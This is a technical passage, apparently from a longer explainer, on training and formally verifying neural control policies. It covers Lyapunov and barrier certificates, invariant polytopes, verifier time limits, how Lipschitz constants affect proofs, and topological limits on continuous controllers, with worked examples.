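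After the first stage, the cartpole policies worked in simulation, but V failed to decrease at some states. The second stage, retraining on these violations, raised the formal success rate from 0% to 100%. It didn't work alone because, without a good starting point, violations accumulated faster than training could remove them.

The first-stage policies may have been certifiable with a different V. The verifier checked each policy only with the V from the same training run, and the second stage then changed both the policy and V. Training a new V for a fixed first-stage policy would show whether the policy or its certificate caused the failure.

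### Training until a polytope is invariant

A policy can also have an invariance proof without a Lyapunov function. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, choose a polytope, a region with flat faces, and train the policy until the velocity points inwards or along the face at every point of the boundary.

Their simplest example shows why a box isn't enough. The plant is a double integrator with position x₁ and velocity x₂. No controller can make the box with both variables between −1 and 1 invariant, because at the corner (1, 1) the position is already increasing and no input can stop it immediately. Adding the constraint that x₁ + x₂ must also lie between −1 and 1 cuts off that corner and the opposite one. With the input u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, the smaller region is invariant:

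- **Where x₁ = 1**, the new constraint means that x₂ is at most 0. The position therefore isn't increasing.
- **Where x₂ = 1**, x₁ lies between −1 and 0. The velocity changes at a rate of −2x₁ − 3, which is at most −1.
- **Where x₁ + x₂ = 1**, the sum changes at a rate of −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The other three faces follow by symmetry.

For a neural policy, the program computes a guaranteed bound on the velocity across each face. These bounds can be loose. In the example, the sum moves inwards at a speed of 2, but the program guarantees only 4/3. The training penalty is positive unless every bound points inwards by at least a small margin. The program adjusts the policy and some free parameters in the bounding method until every face passes.

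The first neural test was a segway with three state variables and 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter. The program trained the network to imitate a linear regulator while keeping the polytope invariant. Training took 11 seconds after 139 seconds of setup. Harapanahalli and Coogan compare this with the method in *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which trains the policy first and then verifies a sublevel set of a Lyapunov function. That method took 46 minutes, but its certified set was about 100 times as large by volume.

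The second test was a line of vehicles that share one neural policy, with a disturbance of up to 10% on each vehicle's input. Training took 7 seconds for four vehicles (8 state variables) and 17 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). The method scales well because it needs only one bound per face of the polytope, which has 168 faces for 56 state variables. A grid with just two points per axis would have 2⁵⁶ points, or about 7 × 10¹⁶.

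All six reported examples ended in a proof, but this isn't a success rate because the algorithm stops only when the invariance test passes. A failed run would continue until someone stopped it. Measuring a success rate would require a time limit and a count of the runs that exceeded it.

The result also depends on the polytope, which stays fixed during training. If no policy can make the chosen polytope invariant, training fails even if a slightly different polytope would have worked.

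### What five runs can show

Five successes in five runs are weak evidence of a high success rate. If the true rate were 48%, five successes in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time. The exact 95% intervals are wide for every possible result:

| Successes in five runs | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 4 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 3 | 15% to 95% |
| 2 | 5% to 85% |
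| 1 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 0 | 0% to 52% |

It would take 36 successes in a row to raise the lower end of the interval above 90%.

Most differences within a single row of the comparison by Li and colleagues could be due to chance. On the pendulum with a weak motor, their method succeeded five times and the method of Shi and colleagues twice. If the two methods were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 17% of the time. On the cartpole, where the counts were five and one, the probability is just under 5%.

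The seven plants together give much stronger evidence. The method of Shi and colleagues failed in 13 of its 35 runs, while the newer method never failed. If the choice of method made no difference on any plant, the chance that all 13 failures would come from the method of Shi and colleagues would be about 1 in 40,000. Luck with random seeds therefore probably does not explain the overall difference, although unequal tuning could still contribute to it.

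Pooling the 60 runs by Ledesma Martin and Pauli gives an interval of 91% to nearly 100% for the success rate. This wrongly treats the runs as independent trials with the same success rate, when they cover two plants and six forms of V and reuse the same five random seeds. The interval for any one combination of plant and V is still as wide as the table shows.

### Time limits

A success rate can change completely with the verifier and the time limit. Li and colleagues give example verification times for one policy on each of their seven plants. With α,β-CROWN, each plant with two state variables took about 4 seconds or less, while the cartpole took 21 hours. The solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours on the smaller plants and gave no answer for the cartpole. Applying two different limits to these times gives:

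| Verifier | Proofs within 15 minutes | Proofs within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| dReal | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The policies and their Lyapunov functions are the same throughout the table. With the 15-minute limit that Ledesma Martin and Pauli used, the cartpole would count as a failure with either verifier. The limit can affect their own results too. In a separate test without a time limit, a run for the path-following vehicle took almost 16 minutes in total.

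In an even clearer example from Shi and colleagues, the training program keeps splitting the pieces of the box that it cannot yet verify. For a quadrotor with incomplete sensor information, it finished with about 20 million pieces, 94% of which already passed. When α,β-CROWN started again from the undivided box, it had not finished after 12 hours, but when it started from the pieces that training had produced, it proved the whole condition in 0.8 hours. The policy was the same in both attempts, so the difference came from where the verifier started.

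### Selective reporting and tuned benchmarks

Shi and colleagues report one policy for each of nine plant settings, and α,β-CROWN verified all nine. When Li and colleagues repeated the method with five seeds per plant, the success rate ranged from 20% to 100%. The two papers share two authors but may have used different code versions or settings. Even so, a table of finished policies can omit how many training runs were needed to produce them.

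If a method succeeds in 20% of runs, a team that tries ten random seeds has an 89% chance of finding at least one policy with a proof. If the team publishes only that policy, readers don't see the failures and learn almost nothing about how often the method works. The certificate is still valid, because its proof doesn't depend on the other runs.

Missing results can have a similar effect. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the method of Wu and colleagues succeeds on every plant for which it has a result, but it has results for only 3 of the 11 plants. Some results are missing because the method would be difficult to adapt to the plant. Counting the missing results as failures would be unfair, but leaving them out overstates how widely the method applies.

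Errors in code can also create false successes. Shi and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues originally had policies for a vertical take-off aircraft, but Yang and colleagues later found an implementation problem, and training no longer worked after the fix. Li and colleagues found another problem in the published policies of a method by Wang and Fazlyab. For a double integrator, the policy applied an input of 0.37 at the supposed equilibrium, where the correct input is zero, so the state would accelerate away from the point to which the certificate was meant to prove convergence.

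Most of these studies also use the same few plants. Ledesma Martin and Pauli take their two plants, training boxes and division into cells from Wu and colleagues. Shi and colleagues follow the network designs of Yang and colleagues. Shared benchmarks make methods easier to compare, but researchers have also had years to find settings that work on them. Li and colleagues say that their method needs less tuning than earlier ones, but that the simulation settings and the weights in the training objective still need careful adjustment.

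A fairer test would fix all settings using one group of plants, then measure the success rate on another, with a stated time limit and every run included. Reporting the number of verification attempts and the size of each certified set would also help.

### What a failed proof means

A verifier can fail even when the closed loop converges from every state. Consider this constructed example with two state variables:

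x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t)

Every trajectory converges to the origin, because x₂ halves at each step and its effect on x₁ shrinks to zero. But the proof fails if V is the squared distance from the origin, because the state (0, 1) moves to (2, 0.5) and V rises from 1 to 4.25. A better verifier wouldn't help, since V really does increase.

A different V solves the problem without changing the policy or plant. With V = x₁² + 8x₂², the decrease in one step is 0.75x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂², which is positive everywhere except at the origin, so every sublevel set of this V is invariant.

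It therefore matters how a proof fails:

- **The verifier runs out of time or its bounds are too loose.** The inequality may still be true. The quadrotor proof that failed to finish in 12 hours was of this kind.
- **The verifier finds a state at which V doesn't decrease.** This V cannot prove convergence from a set that contains the state, but another V might.
- **The verifier finds a state in the candidate set from which the closed loop leaves the set.** The candidate set isn't invariant, but a smaller or larger one might be.
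- **A trajectory breaks a constraint.** Its starting state lies outside the true safe region, so no invariant set within the constraints can contain it.

The mixed-integer method of Schwan and colleagues represents the network and the linear plant exactly, which removes some of this uncertainty. If the solver finishes and finds that the expert's cost doesn't fall, a loose approximation of the network can't be the cause. But the policy may still be stable, because the cost is only one possible Lyapunov function.

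To show that a policy has no invariant set in a region, a program would have to prove that every trajectory starting there eventually leaves it. No such proof is possible if the region contains an equilibrium of the closed loop, because the equilibrium is itself an invariant set.

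## Does an invariant set exist only if the controller is smooth?

No, every closed loop has a largest invariant set within its constraints, even if its policy is discontinuous. This set, the true safe region, is the union of all the invariant sets that lie within the constraints. The union is itself invariant because any state in it belongs to one of those sets, and the trajectory from that state never leaves that set.

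The largest invariant set can be empty even when the policy is smooth. Suppose the plant from the running example, dx/dt = x + u, always receives the input u = 1, and x must stay between 0 and 2. Within that range x rises at a rate of at least 1, so every trajectory eventually exceeds 2.

Smoothness does affect which proofs work and whether trajectories converge as well as stay safe.

### Unique trajectories and boundary tests

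In discrete time, the next state is g(x), so a jump in the policy causes no difficulty. In continuous time, a jump can leave the equations without a solution. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a state that moves with velocity −1 when x ≥ 0 and velocity 1 when x < 0. A state at x = 0 cannot stay there, because its velocity is −1, and it cannot move left, because the velocity there is 1. Sontag avoids the problem by reading the state at set times and holding the input constant in between, as a computer running the policy would.

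If the dynamics are only continuous, a trajectory can leave a set that passes a boundary test. For example, when dx/dt = 2√|x|, the interval from −1 to 0 passes Nagumo's test because the velocity points inwards at −1 and is zero at 0. But a state at 0 can either stay there for ever or follow x = t², which leaves the interval.

A finite Lipschitz constant rules out both problems. Networks of ReLU or tanh units have one, so if the plant's equations are Lipschitz too, each starting state has exactly one trajectory. By Nagumo's test, a closed set is then invariant if and only if the velocity never points out of it. Harapanahalli and colleagues apply this test to boxes, then follow their velocity bounds forward in time to obtain a nested family of smaller invariant boxes.

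### An exact test for piecewise-linear certificates

Suppose a ReLU network h defines a candidate set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. The usual test for invariance uses the gradient of h, which doesn't exist at the network's kinks. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that doesn't need h to be differentiable.

The network h divides the state space into cells and equals wᵢ·x + bᵢ in cell i. Let v(x) be the closed-loop velocity. The set is invariant if and only if wᵢ·v(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in cell i, for every cell that contains a flat piece of the boundary and not just a corner. The theorem assumes that v is locally Lipschitz, that h is positive inside the set and zero exactly on its boundary, and that the set has no isolated points or thin spikes.

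On a flat piece, wᵢ points into the set, so the inequality is Nagumo's test. A corner needs no separate check. Because v is continuous, the velocity there is the limit of the velocities on each adjoining piece, so it satisfies all their inequalities. An earlier exact test by Zhang and colleagues had to check every combination of cells that meet. If ten cells meet at a point, that test checks 1,023 combinations, whereas the new one checks at most ten cells.

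The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so one boundary point that violates it proves that the set isn't invariant. Ren and colleagues tested 24 network certificates on systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 valid and 7 invalid, with each taking from 4 seconds to almost 9 hours. Zhang and colleagues' method verified only 5, all in two dimensions. To be valid, a certificate's set also had to contain the given starting states and exclude the unsafe ones, so the sets of the 7 invalid certificates may still be invariant.

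### When must a certificate exist?

Converse theorems start from a stable closed loop and prove that it has a Lyapunov function. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) surveys how much smoothness these theorems assume. In continuous time, Massera's original theorem assumes continuously differentiable equations, while Zubov's assumes only locally Lipschitz ones. In discrete time, a stable equilibrium has a smooth Lyapunov function if the map is continuous.

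Jones and Peet want more from W, the function in *Converse Lyapunov Functions and Converging Inner Approximations to Maximal Regions of Attraction* that is below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. It must also have a finite Lipschitz constant over the entire state space, so that polynomials can approximate it. They assume that:

- the closed-loop equations are twice continuously differentiable, with a bound θ on the velocity and its first two derivatives in a ball that contains the region of attraction
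- trajectories that start within some distance η of the equilibrium converge at an exponential rate δ
- the region of attraction is bounded.

Their function is W(x) = 1 − exp(−λ∫‖x(t)‖^(2β)dt), with λ > θ/η^(2β) and β > θ/(2δ) + 1/2. λ must be large because states near the boundary take a long time T to come within η of the equilibrium. In that time, a small difference between two starting states can grow by a factor of e^(θT), which makes the integral very sensitive to the starting state. The outer exponential shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λη^(2β)T), which more than cancels this growth.

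A tanh policy on a smooth plant can meet the differentiability condition, but ReLU policies and clipped inputs generally can't. The running example fails it at x = 1/k, where clipping begins, yet W = x² describes its region of attraction exactly. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Meeting them also doesn't guarantee a certificate of any particular form. Jones and Peet cite a polynomial system that converges from every state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

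For safety without convergence, *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) starts from the known result that if some Lipschitz policy keeps a bounded set h(x) ≥ 0 invariant, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the set's boundary, then h itself can serve as the certificate. For unbounded sets, the paper shows that one choice of h can work while another choice for the same set fails.

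Discontinuous policies can have certificates, but only if the closed loop tolerates small errors. Kellett describes a result for discrete-time systems, including discontinuous ones. If a continuous V falls by at least a fixed factor at every step, the system still converges under sufficiently small errors. So if arbitrarily small errors can stop a closed loop from converging, no neural V can satisfy that condition, however long it is trained.

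### Policies that are too gentle

A policy's input can change so slowly with the state that the policy has almost no safe region. To keep the interval from −a to a invariant in the running example, the input must be at most −a at the right end and at least a at the left end. The input must therefore change by at least 2a over a distance of 2a, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

This applies to any policy, not just u = −kx. If the policy's Lipschitz constant L is below 1, trajectories from different starting states separate at least as fast as e^((1−L)t), so at most one starting state can stay within bounded constraints forever. With the constraint −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, the maximal control invariant set runs from −1 to 1, but requiring L ≤ 0.9, perhaps to make the proof easier, would leave every allowed policy with a true safe region of zero length. At L = 1, the policy u = −x keeps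 the whole interval from −1 to 1 safe, but convergence requires a gain above 1.

Some plants converge only under a policy that is not Lipschitz. Sontag's example is dx/dt = x + u³. The policy u = −∛(2x) turns this into dx/dt = −x, but it is infinitely steep at zero. If a policy has Lipschitz constant L and applies no input at zero, then |u| ≤ L|x|. This makes |u³| smaller than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < L^(−3/2), so the state moves away from zero. ReLU and tanh networks are Lipschitz, so they cannot stabilise this plant at zero.

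Such a network can still keep the plant safe. The policy u = −Lx makes the interval from −a to a invariant for every a ≥ L^(−3/2). With L = 10, this includes intervals as small as −0.032 to 0.032.

### Policies that are too steep

In continuous time, the running example has no upper limit on k, but it has one when a computer updates the state in steps. With Euler steps of 0.05, the next state is x + 0.05(x + u), which equals (1.05 − 0.05k)x near zero, where clipping has no effect. The state shrinks only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so k must be between 1 and 41. With a step of length s, the upper limit is 1 + 2/s, so steps of 0.01 raise it to 201.

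Above k = 41, the state overshoots zero by more than its previous distance. But the clipped input can't push it far, and the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 is invariant. By symmetry, it is enough to check x ≥ 0:

- **Up to x = 1/k**, the next state lies between −(0.05 − 1.05/k) and 0.
- **From 1/k to 0.05**, the input is −1 and the next state is 1.05x − 0.05, which lies between −0.05 and 0.0025.

With k = 100, for example, a state that starts at 0.001 moves to −0.004, then to 0.016 and then to −0.034. It keeps switching sign without leaving the interval.

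| Gain k, with steps of 0.05 | States that stay within −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 | States that converge to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Only x = 0 | Only x = 0 |
| Exactly 1 | −1 to 1, ends included | Only x = 0 |
| Between 1 and 41 | −1 to 1, ends included | −1 to 1, ends excluded |
| 41 or more | −1 to 1, ends included | Only states that land exactly on zero, with a total length of zero |

Once k reaches 41, convergence to zero cannot be proved with any V, although the true safe region is as large as before. A slightly weaker proof still works, because V = |x| falls at every step while |x| is between 0.05 and 1. Every trajectory that starts strictly between −1 and 1 therefore enters the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 and stays there. Proofs that exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium have this form, but the neighbourhood must be wide enough to contain the oscillation.

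### Policies that switch between extremes

Reinforcement learning often produces very steep policies. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) reports that trained policies often used the largest or smallest available input, which control engineers call bang-bang control, even though they could choose any value in between.

Optimal control theory offers an explanation. In many plants, the state's rate of change depends linearly on the input. If the reward doesn't penalise large inputs, the quantity that an optimal controller maximises at each moment is also linear in the input, so the best input is usually at one end of the allowed range. A penalty proportional to the input's size makes zero a third possible optimum, while a penalty on the input's square generally makes intermediate inputs optimal.

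Seyde and colleagues tested how much the intermediate inputs mattered by training policies restricted to the two extremes. With four learning algorithms, on simulated robots and other standard tasks, these policies generally achieved about as much reward as the unrestricted ones.

The two policies balanced the cartpole's pole differently, which matters for certificates. The unrestricted policy swung the pole up with extreme inputs and then balanced it with inputs close to zero. The two-valued policy had to keep applying full force in one direction or the other to balance it.

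The same thing happens in the running example if the input can be only −1 or 1. Zero is no longer an equilibrium, since neither input holds the state there. A policy that always pushes towards zero still keeps the interval from −0.05 to 0.05 invariant with steps of 0.05. Convergence to the target can't be proved, so a verifier should look for a small invariant set around it. Seyde and colleagues measured reward and didn't compute invariant sets, so their results don't show how large the safe regions of such policies are.

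### What continuity costs around an obstacle

For some tasks, a continuous policy must fail from some starting states. Sontag describes a dog that wants to reach a cat on the other side of an obstacle. The dog goes round the left side from some starting positions and round the right from others, so its rule for choosing a direction must be discontinuous somewhere between them.

Milnor's theorem gives the general result that if a closed loop is locally Lipschitz, the region of attraction of a stable equilibrium can be smoothly stretched into ordinary space. *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) also applies the theorem to obstacles. A plane with a hole in it can't be stretched this way, so no locally Lipschitz policy can steer every obstacle-free state to one stable point.

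Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for reaching a goal within a time limit. If a set of starting states forms a loop around the obstacle, then under a continuous policy the states reached after any given time also form a loop. To end up in a goal region that doesn't surround the obstacle, the loop would have to cross the obstacle, so at least one trajectory would hit it.

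These results don't show how much volume a continuous policy loses. A robot that can stop may lose only a curve of starting states behind the obstacle, which has no area. It can wait there safely, so it loses only convergence. But a vehicle that must keep moving can lose a band of safe starting states.

A constructed example shows how the width of the band depends on the policy's Lipschitz constant. A vehicle drives forwards at constant speed towards a barrier that it will reach in 2 seconds. The barrier covers sideways positions y from −1 to 1, and the policy controls the sideways velocity, which must stay between −1 and 1. The vehicle starts at any y between −3 and 3.

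Steering at full speed away from the centre avoids the barrier from every start, but this policy is discontinuous at y = 0. Every continuous policy hits the barrier from some start. A vehicle that starts at −3 must finish at −1 or below, and one that starts at 3 must finish at 1 or above. The final position depends continuously on the starting position, so some start in between leads to the barrier.

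With the continuous policy u = ky, clipped to the allowed range, the vehicle crashes if it starts closer to the centre than e^(−(k+1))/k, for k of at least 1:

| Lipschitz constant k | Width of the failing band | Share of the starting range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.83% |
| 5 | 0.0010 | 0.017% |

A gentler policy therefore loses more of the safe region. Testing can easily miss the band for a steep policy. With k = 5, 1,000 random starts have an 85% chance of all succeeding.

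Zou and colleagues found a similarly narrow band of failing starts, less than a centimetre wide, in a driving simulation. Their continuous policies steered left from the left of the road and right from the right, but went almost straight ahead from the middle. They also tested a mobile robot travelling at 0.3 m/s. With a continuous policy, it avoided a square obstacle from starts on either side but hit it from the centre. A policy that could switch abruptly between steering left and right avoided the obstacle from every start they tried.

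Jumps can also make a controller sensitive to measurement errors. Kellett describes a policy that steers a tricycle to a target point. From some starting positions, the policy must jump between turning left and turning right. Tiny measurement errors near the jump can make the policy switch back and forth, so the tricycle never approaches the target. Holding each decision for a short time helps. If the vehicle in the constructed example kept each input for 0.1 seconds, it would move 0.1 sideways before deciding again, so measurement errors below 0.05 couldn't reverse its choice.

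Obstacles also limit what a certificate can cover. Mestres and Cortés show that if there is a bounded obstacle, no Lyapunov function and barrier function can be strictly compatible over the whole obstacle-free region. This means that at some state, no single input satisfies both conditions with a margin.

### Obstructions without an obstacle

The plant's equations can have the same effect as an obstacle. Mestres and Cortés give an example on a disc of radius √10, where the state (x, y) always moves along the straight line through the centre. Its velocity is (mx, my), where

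m = ((u − 1)² − (x − 1))((u + 1)² + (x − 2)).

The state moves inwards when m is negative. Every state has an input that makes m negative, but these inputs lie around −1 when x is below 1 and around 1 when x is above 2. When x is between 1 and 2, inputs in both ranges work, but those in the gap between them do not. Mestres and Cortés prove that no continuous policy keeps the disc invariant, because its input would have to pass through the gap somewhere on the boundary.

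A policy with one jump does much better. If u = −1 for x up to 1.5 and u = 1 beyond that, m is negative everywhere on the disc. The whole disc is then invariant and every state converges to the centre. The smooth function V = x² + y² is a certificate for both properties.

Under a continuous policy, states in at most 87.4% of the disc's area can converge, compared with 100% under the policy with one jump. On any line from the centre that extends past x = 2, a continuous policy's input must cross the gap by the time x reaches 2. The state stops or moves outwards there, so states farther out on the same line cannot converge. This rules out all states with x ≥ 2, which make up 12.6% of the disc's area.

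No continuous policy can stabilise a wheeled cart at a chosen position and heading, even on an empty floor. Brockett's theorem says that a continuous policy can stabilise a target only if the plant can produce small velocities in every direction of its state space, using states and inputs close to the target. Sontag shows that a cart that can drive and turn but can't slide sideways fails this test. Keeping the cart safe on the empty floor is trivial, because with zero input it stays where it is and every set of states is invariant. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) develops stronger tests than Brockett's, including tests for whether continuous feedback can keep a system safe.

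## Does a smaller Lipschitz constant make an invariant set easier to prove?

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes an invariant set easier to prove if the verifier uses the constant to extend its results to states it hasn't checked. The verifier can then check fewer states or certify a larger set. Other verifiers depend on the constant less directly. In experiments, smaller constants have mostly coincided with faster proofs, but not always with larger certified sets.

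### Checking a grid with a margin

Suppose a function h must be negative at every state in a region, but a program can compute it only at a finite number of grid points. Choose the grid so that every state lies within a distance r of some grid point, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of h. If h(p) is below −L·r at a grid point p, then for every state x within r of p,

h(x) ≤ h(p) + L·r < 0.

Each grid point that passes with the margin L·r therefore proves the inequality for the states around it as well.

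In the running example, V = x² changes at rate 2h(x), where h(x) = x(x + u), so V falls wherever h is negative. The input u changes at most k times as fast as x, so the slope of h is at most |x + u| + |x|(1 + k). For k = 2 and x between −1 and 1, the first term is at most 0.5 and the second at most 3, which gives h a Lipschitz constant of L = 3.5.

With r = 0.02, the grid points are 0.04 apart and the margin is 0.07. The grid points at distances between 0.28 and 0.92 from zero pass, and each covers another 0.02 on either side, so V falls at every distance from 0.26 to 0.94. The interval from −0.94 to 0.94 is invariant and covers 94% of the region of attraction. Every trajectory in it gets within 0.26 of zero. Closer in, V falls too slowly to meet the margin, so proving convergence would require a finer grid or a separate argument.

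For k = 20, the same formula gives an L of about 22 and a margin of 0.44. But h never goes below −0.25, its value at x = 1/2, so no grid point passes and the test certifies nothing, even though the region of attraction is unchanged.

The steepness of the policy isn't really to blame. The exact Lipschitz constant of h is 1 for k = 2 and 1.9 for k = 20, and it stays below 2 however large k becomes. The bound is much larger for two reasons:

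- The policy is steep only within 1/k of zero, but the bound combines that steepness with the largest value of |x|, where the clipped input is constant.
- Near zero, u moves in the opposite direction to x, so their slopes partly cancel. A Lipschitz constant carries no sign, so the bound adds them.

| Gain k | Constant used | Margin | Distances from zero at which V provably falls |
|---|---|---|---|
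| 2 | 3.5 (bound) | 0.07 | 0.26 to 0.94 |
| 2 | 1 (exact) | 0.02 | 0.14 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 22 (bound) | 0.44 | None |
| 20 | 1.9 (exact) | 0.038 | 0.06 to 0.98 |

With the exact constants, the steep policy does slightly better than the gentle one, because V falls faster near zero.

### How the number of cells grows

A finer grid can make up for a large Lipschitz constant. If h is at most −m throughout a box of width w in n dimensions, the test needs cells with a radius of about m/L, so covering the box takes about (wL/(2m))^n cells. Doubling L multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions, 64 in six and 256 in eight.

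For k = 20, bringing the margin back down to 0.07 would require a radius of 0.0032 and therefore 6.3 times as many cells. That increase hardly matters in one dimension, but the same factor in every direction would mean 39 times as many cells in two dimensions and about 61,000 times as many in six.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work of verification by splitting a failed cell only if a finer grid could fix the failure.

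### The controller's constant and the certificate's

The margin depends on both the policy and V. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, give the formula for discrete time, where the condition is that V(g(x)) − V(x) is negative. Let L_π, L_f and L_V be the Lipschitz constants of the policy, the plant and V, with distance measured as the sum of the changes in all coordinates. The formula follows in three steps:

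1. Moving the state by a distance d changes the input by at most L_π·d.
2. The state and input together change by at most (1 + L_π)d, so the next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)d.
3. V changes by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)d at the next state, and by at most L_V·d at the current one.

The total Lipschitz constant is L = L_V·L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V. Berkenkamp and colleagues use it to certify regions of attraction while learning a model of the plant from data. Their guarantee holds only with a chosen high probability because they use a statistical model instead of the exact plant equations.

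Dividing V by 10 divides L_V by 10, but it also divides the decrease in V by 10, so exactly the same grid points pass. A lower L_V helps only if the decrease doesn't shrink in proportion. Dividing the policy's output by 10 divides L_π by 10, but it also changes the closed loop, which may no longer be stable. If L_V and L_f are both 1, raising L_π from 2 to 20 raises L from 4 to 22, and rescaling V can't offset the effect of that increase.

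### Why computed constants are too large

The exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is rarely available to a verifier, and Badings and colleagues describe it as intractable to compute. A common upper bound is the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in its input.

The clipped policy in the running example shows how this overstates the constant. It is a small ReLU network:

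u = 1 − ReLU(kx + 1) + ReLU(kx − 1).

A change of d in x changes the input to both hidden units by kd, so the first layer has norm k√2. The output layer has weights −1 and 1, so its norm is √2. The product is 2k, twice the true constant. It is too large because the output layer stretches a change by its full norm only when the two units move in opposite directions, which never happens here.

This factor of two also shrinks the certified set. For k = 2, using 4 as the policy's constant raises L from 3.5 to 5.5 and the margin from 0.07 to 0.11. The certified interval then reaches 0.86 on each side instead of 0.94, although the policy, V and grid are the same. In a deeper network, the overestimates can multiply across layers, so a factor of two at each of five layers would make the bound 32 times too large.

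Badings and colleagues get tighter bounds by weighting the hidden units differently when measuring distances. They also compute the range of V in each cell directly, which usually gives a tighter bound than using V's Lipschitz constant.

### Distilling a smoother controller

In an older experiment, Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Cocktail*, 2021) trained controllers to have lower Lipschitz constants and then tried to verify them. For each plant, they used reinforcement learning to choose how much weight to give each of two existing controllers in each state. This mixture was too complicated to verify, so they trained a single network to imitate it.

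This network was trained in two ways. Direct distillation only copied the mixture's inputs. Robust distillation also penalised large weights and, on randomly chosen training steps, shifted the state in the direction that most increased the imitation error. This encourages the network to give similar inputs in neighbouring states.

The table compares the two networks. The safe share is the fraction of 500 sampled starting states from which a simulation stayed within the constraints.

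| Plant | Constant, direct | Constant, robust | Safe share, direct | Safe share, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator with a control input | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| System with three state variables | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Cartpole | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

For the formal analysis, Wang and colleagues approximated each network with a Bernstein polynomial and treated the approximation error as an extra disturbance. On an interval of length 1, a polynomial of degree d has an error of at most L/(2√d), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the function it approximates. By this bound, a function with L = 20.5 needs a degree about seven times as high as one with L = 7.6 to guarantee the same accuracy.

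Computing an invariant set for the oscillator took about 32 minutes with the robust network and about 11 hours with the direct one. The direct network's set was also smaller. The polynomials approximating the direct network had a slightly larger error despite their higher degree, so the proof had to allow for a larger disturbance.

In simulations with starting states throughout the constraint box, both networks kept about 98% to 99% of those states safe for 100 steps. Their true safe regions are therefore probably almost the same size, and the direct network's certified set is probably smaller because its proof is more conservative. Wang and colleagues plot both certified sets but don't give their areas, so neither coverage ratio is known.

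For the plant with three state variables, the attempted safety proof was limited to 15 steps from a small box of starting states. The analysis finished within minutes for the robust network, but hit a memory fault after 12 steps for the direct one. The paper reports no formal result for the cartpole.

These results fit the idea that a lower constant helps, but robust distillation also changed the policy, and a network trained on shifted states may be easier to approximate for other reasons. The constants in the table are products of layer norms, which a penalty on large weights reduces directly, so the true constants may differ by less.

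*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) also limits the Lipschitz constants of imitation policies, but its purpose is to bound how much observation noise can change a policy's output. It uses the layer weights to compute this bound, which doesn't by itself show that the closed loop stays in any set.

### The constant of the imitation error

A network can imitate its expert closely and still fail a test based on Lipschitz constants. Schwan and colleagues compared their mixed-integer proof with an earlier test that uses the imitation error, the difference between the network's input and the expert's. For their double integrator, the earlier test had two levels:

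- If the error is below 0.1673 everywhere, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.
- If the error is below 0.0010 and its Lipschitz constant near the equilibrium is below 0.0436, the state converges to the equilibrium itself.

The larger networks met the first condition, but none met the second. The Lipschitz constant of the error was generally orders of magnitude above the limit. A small error can still have a large Lipschitz constant. If the error rises from −0.001 to 0.001 over a distance of 0.01, its slope is 0.2, more than four times the limit.

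The mixed-integer method proved convergence to the equilibrium for most of these networks, including some too small to pass even the first level. The earlier test had therefore rejected stable policies. That test does take less computation, because its mixed-integer problems are linear, while the direct proof has a quadratic objective.

A large Lipschitz constant for the policy can also shrink a certified set. For their power converter, Schwan and colleagues looked for a ball of states around the equilibrium in which the network's control input is compatible with the constraints. They knew only that the input grows at most L times as fast as the distance from the equilibrium, where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant. This gives a ball of radius c/(a + bL), where a, b and c come from the constraints. When L is large, doubling it roughly halves the radius and quarters the area. They attribute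 the conservatism of the resulting set to the Lipschitz bounds.

### Certificates that need large constants

Sometimes the conditions on V force it to be steep. Badings and colleagues study plants with random disturbances and prove that the state reaches a target without entering an unsafe region, with at least a chosen probability ρ. Their usual certificate must be at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones.

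To prove a probability of 99.9999%, the certificate V must rise from 1 in the starting states to 1,000,000 in the unsafe states. If these states are one unit apart, V's Lipschitz constant is at least 999,999. Taking the logarithm of V reduces the required rise to 13.8. This changes the shape of V, which dividing it by a number would not do. It also makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy, but Badings and colleagues report that the smaller rise matters more in practice. They use the logarithm to prove probabilities as high as 99.9999%, though their proofs are about reaching a target, not invariance.

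### Changing the limit on the certificate

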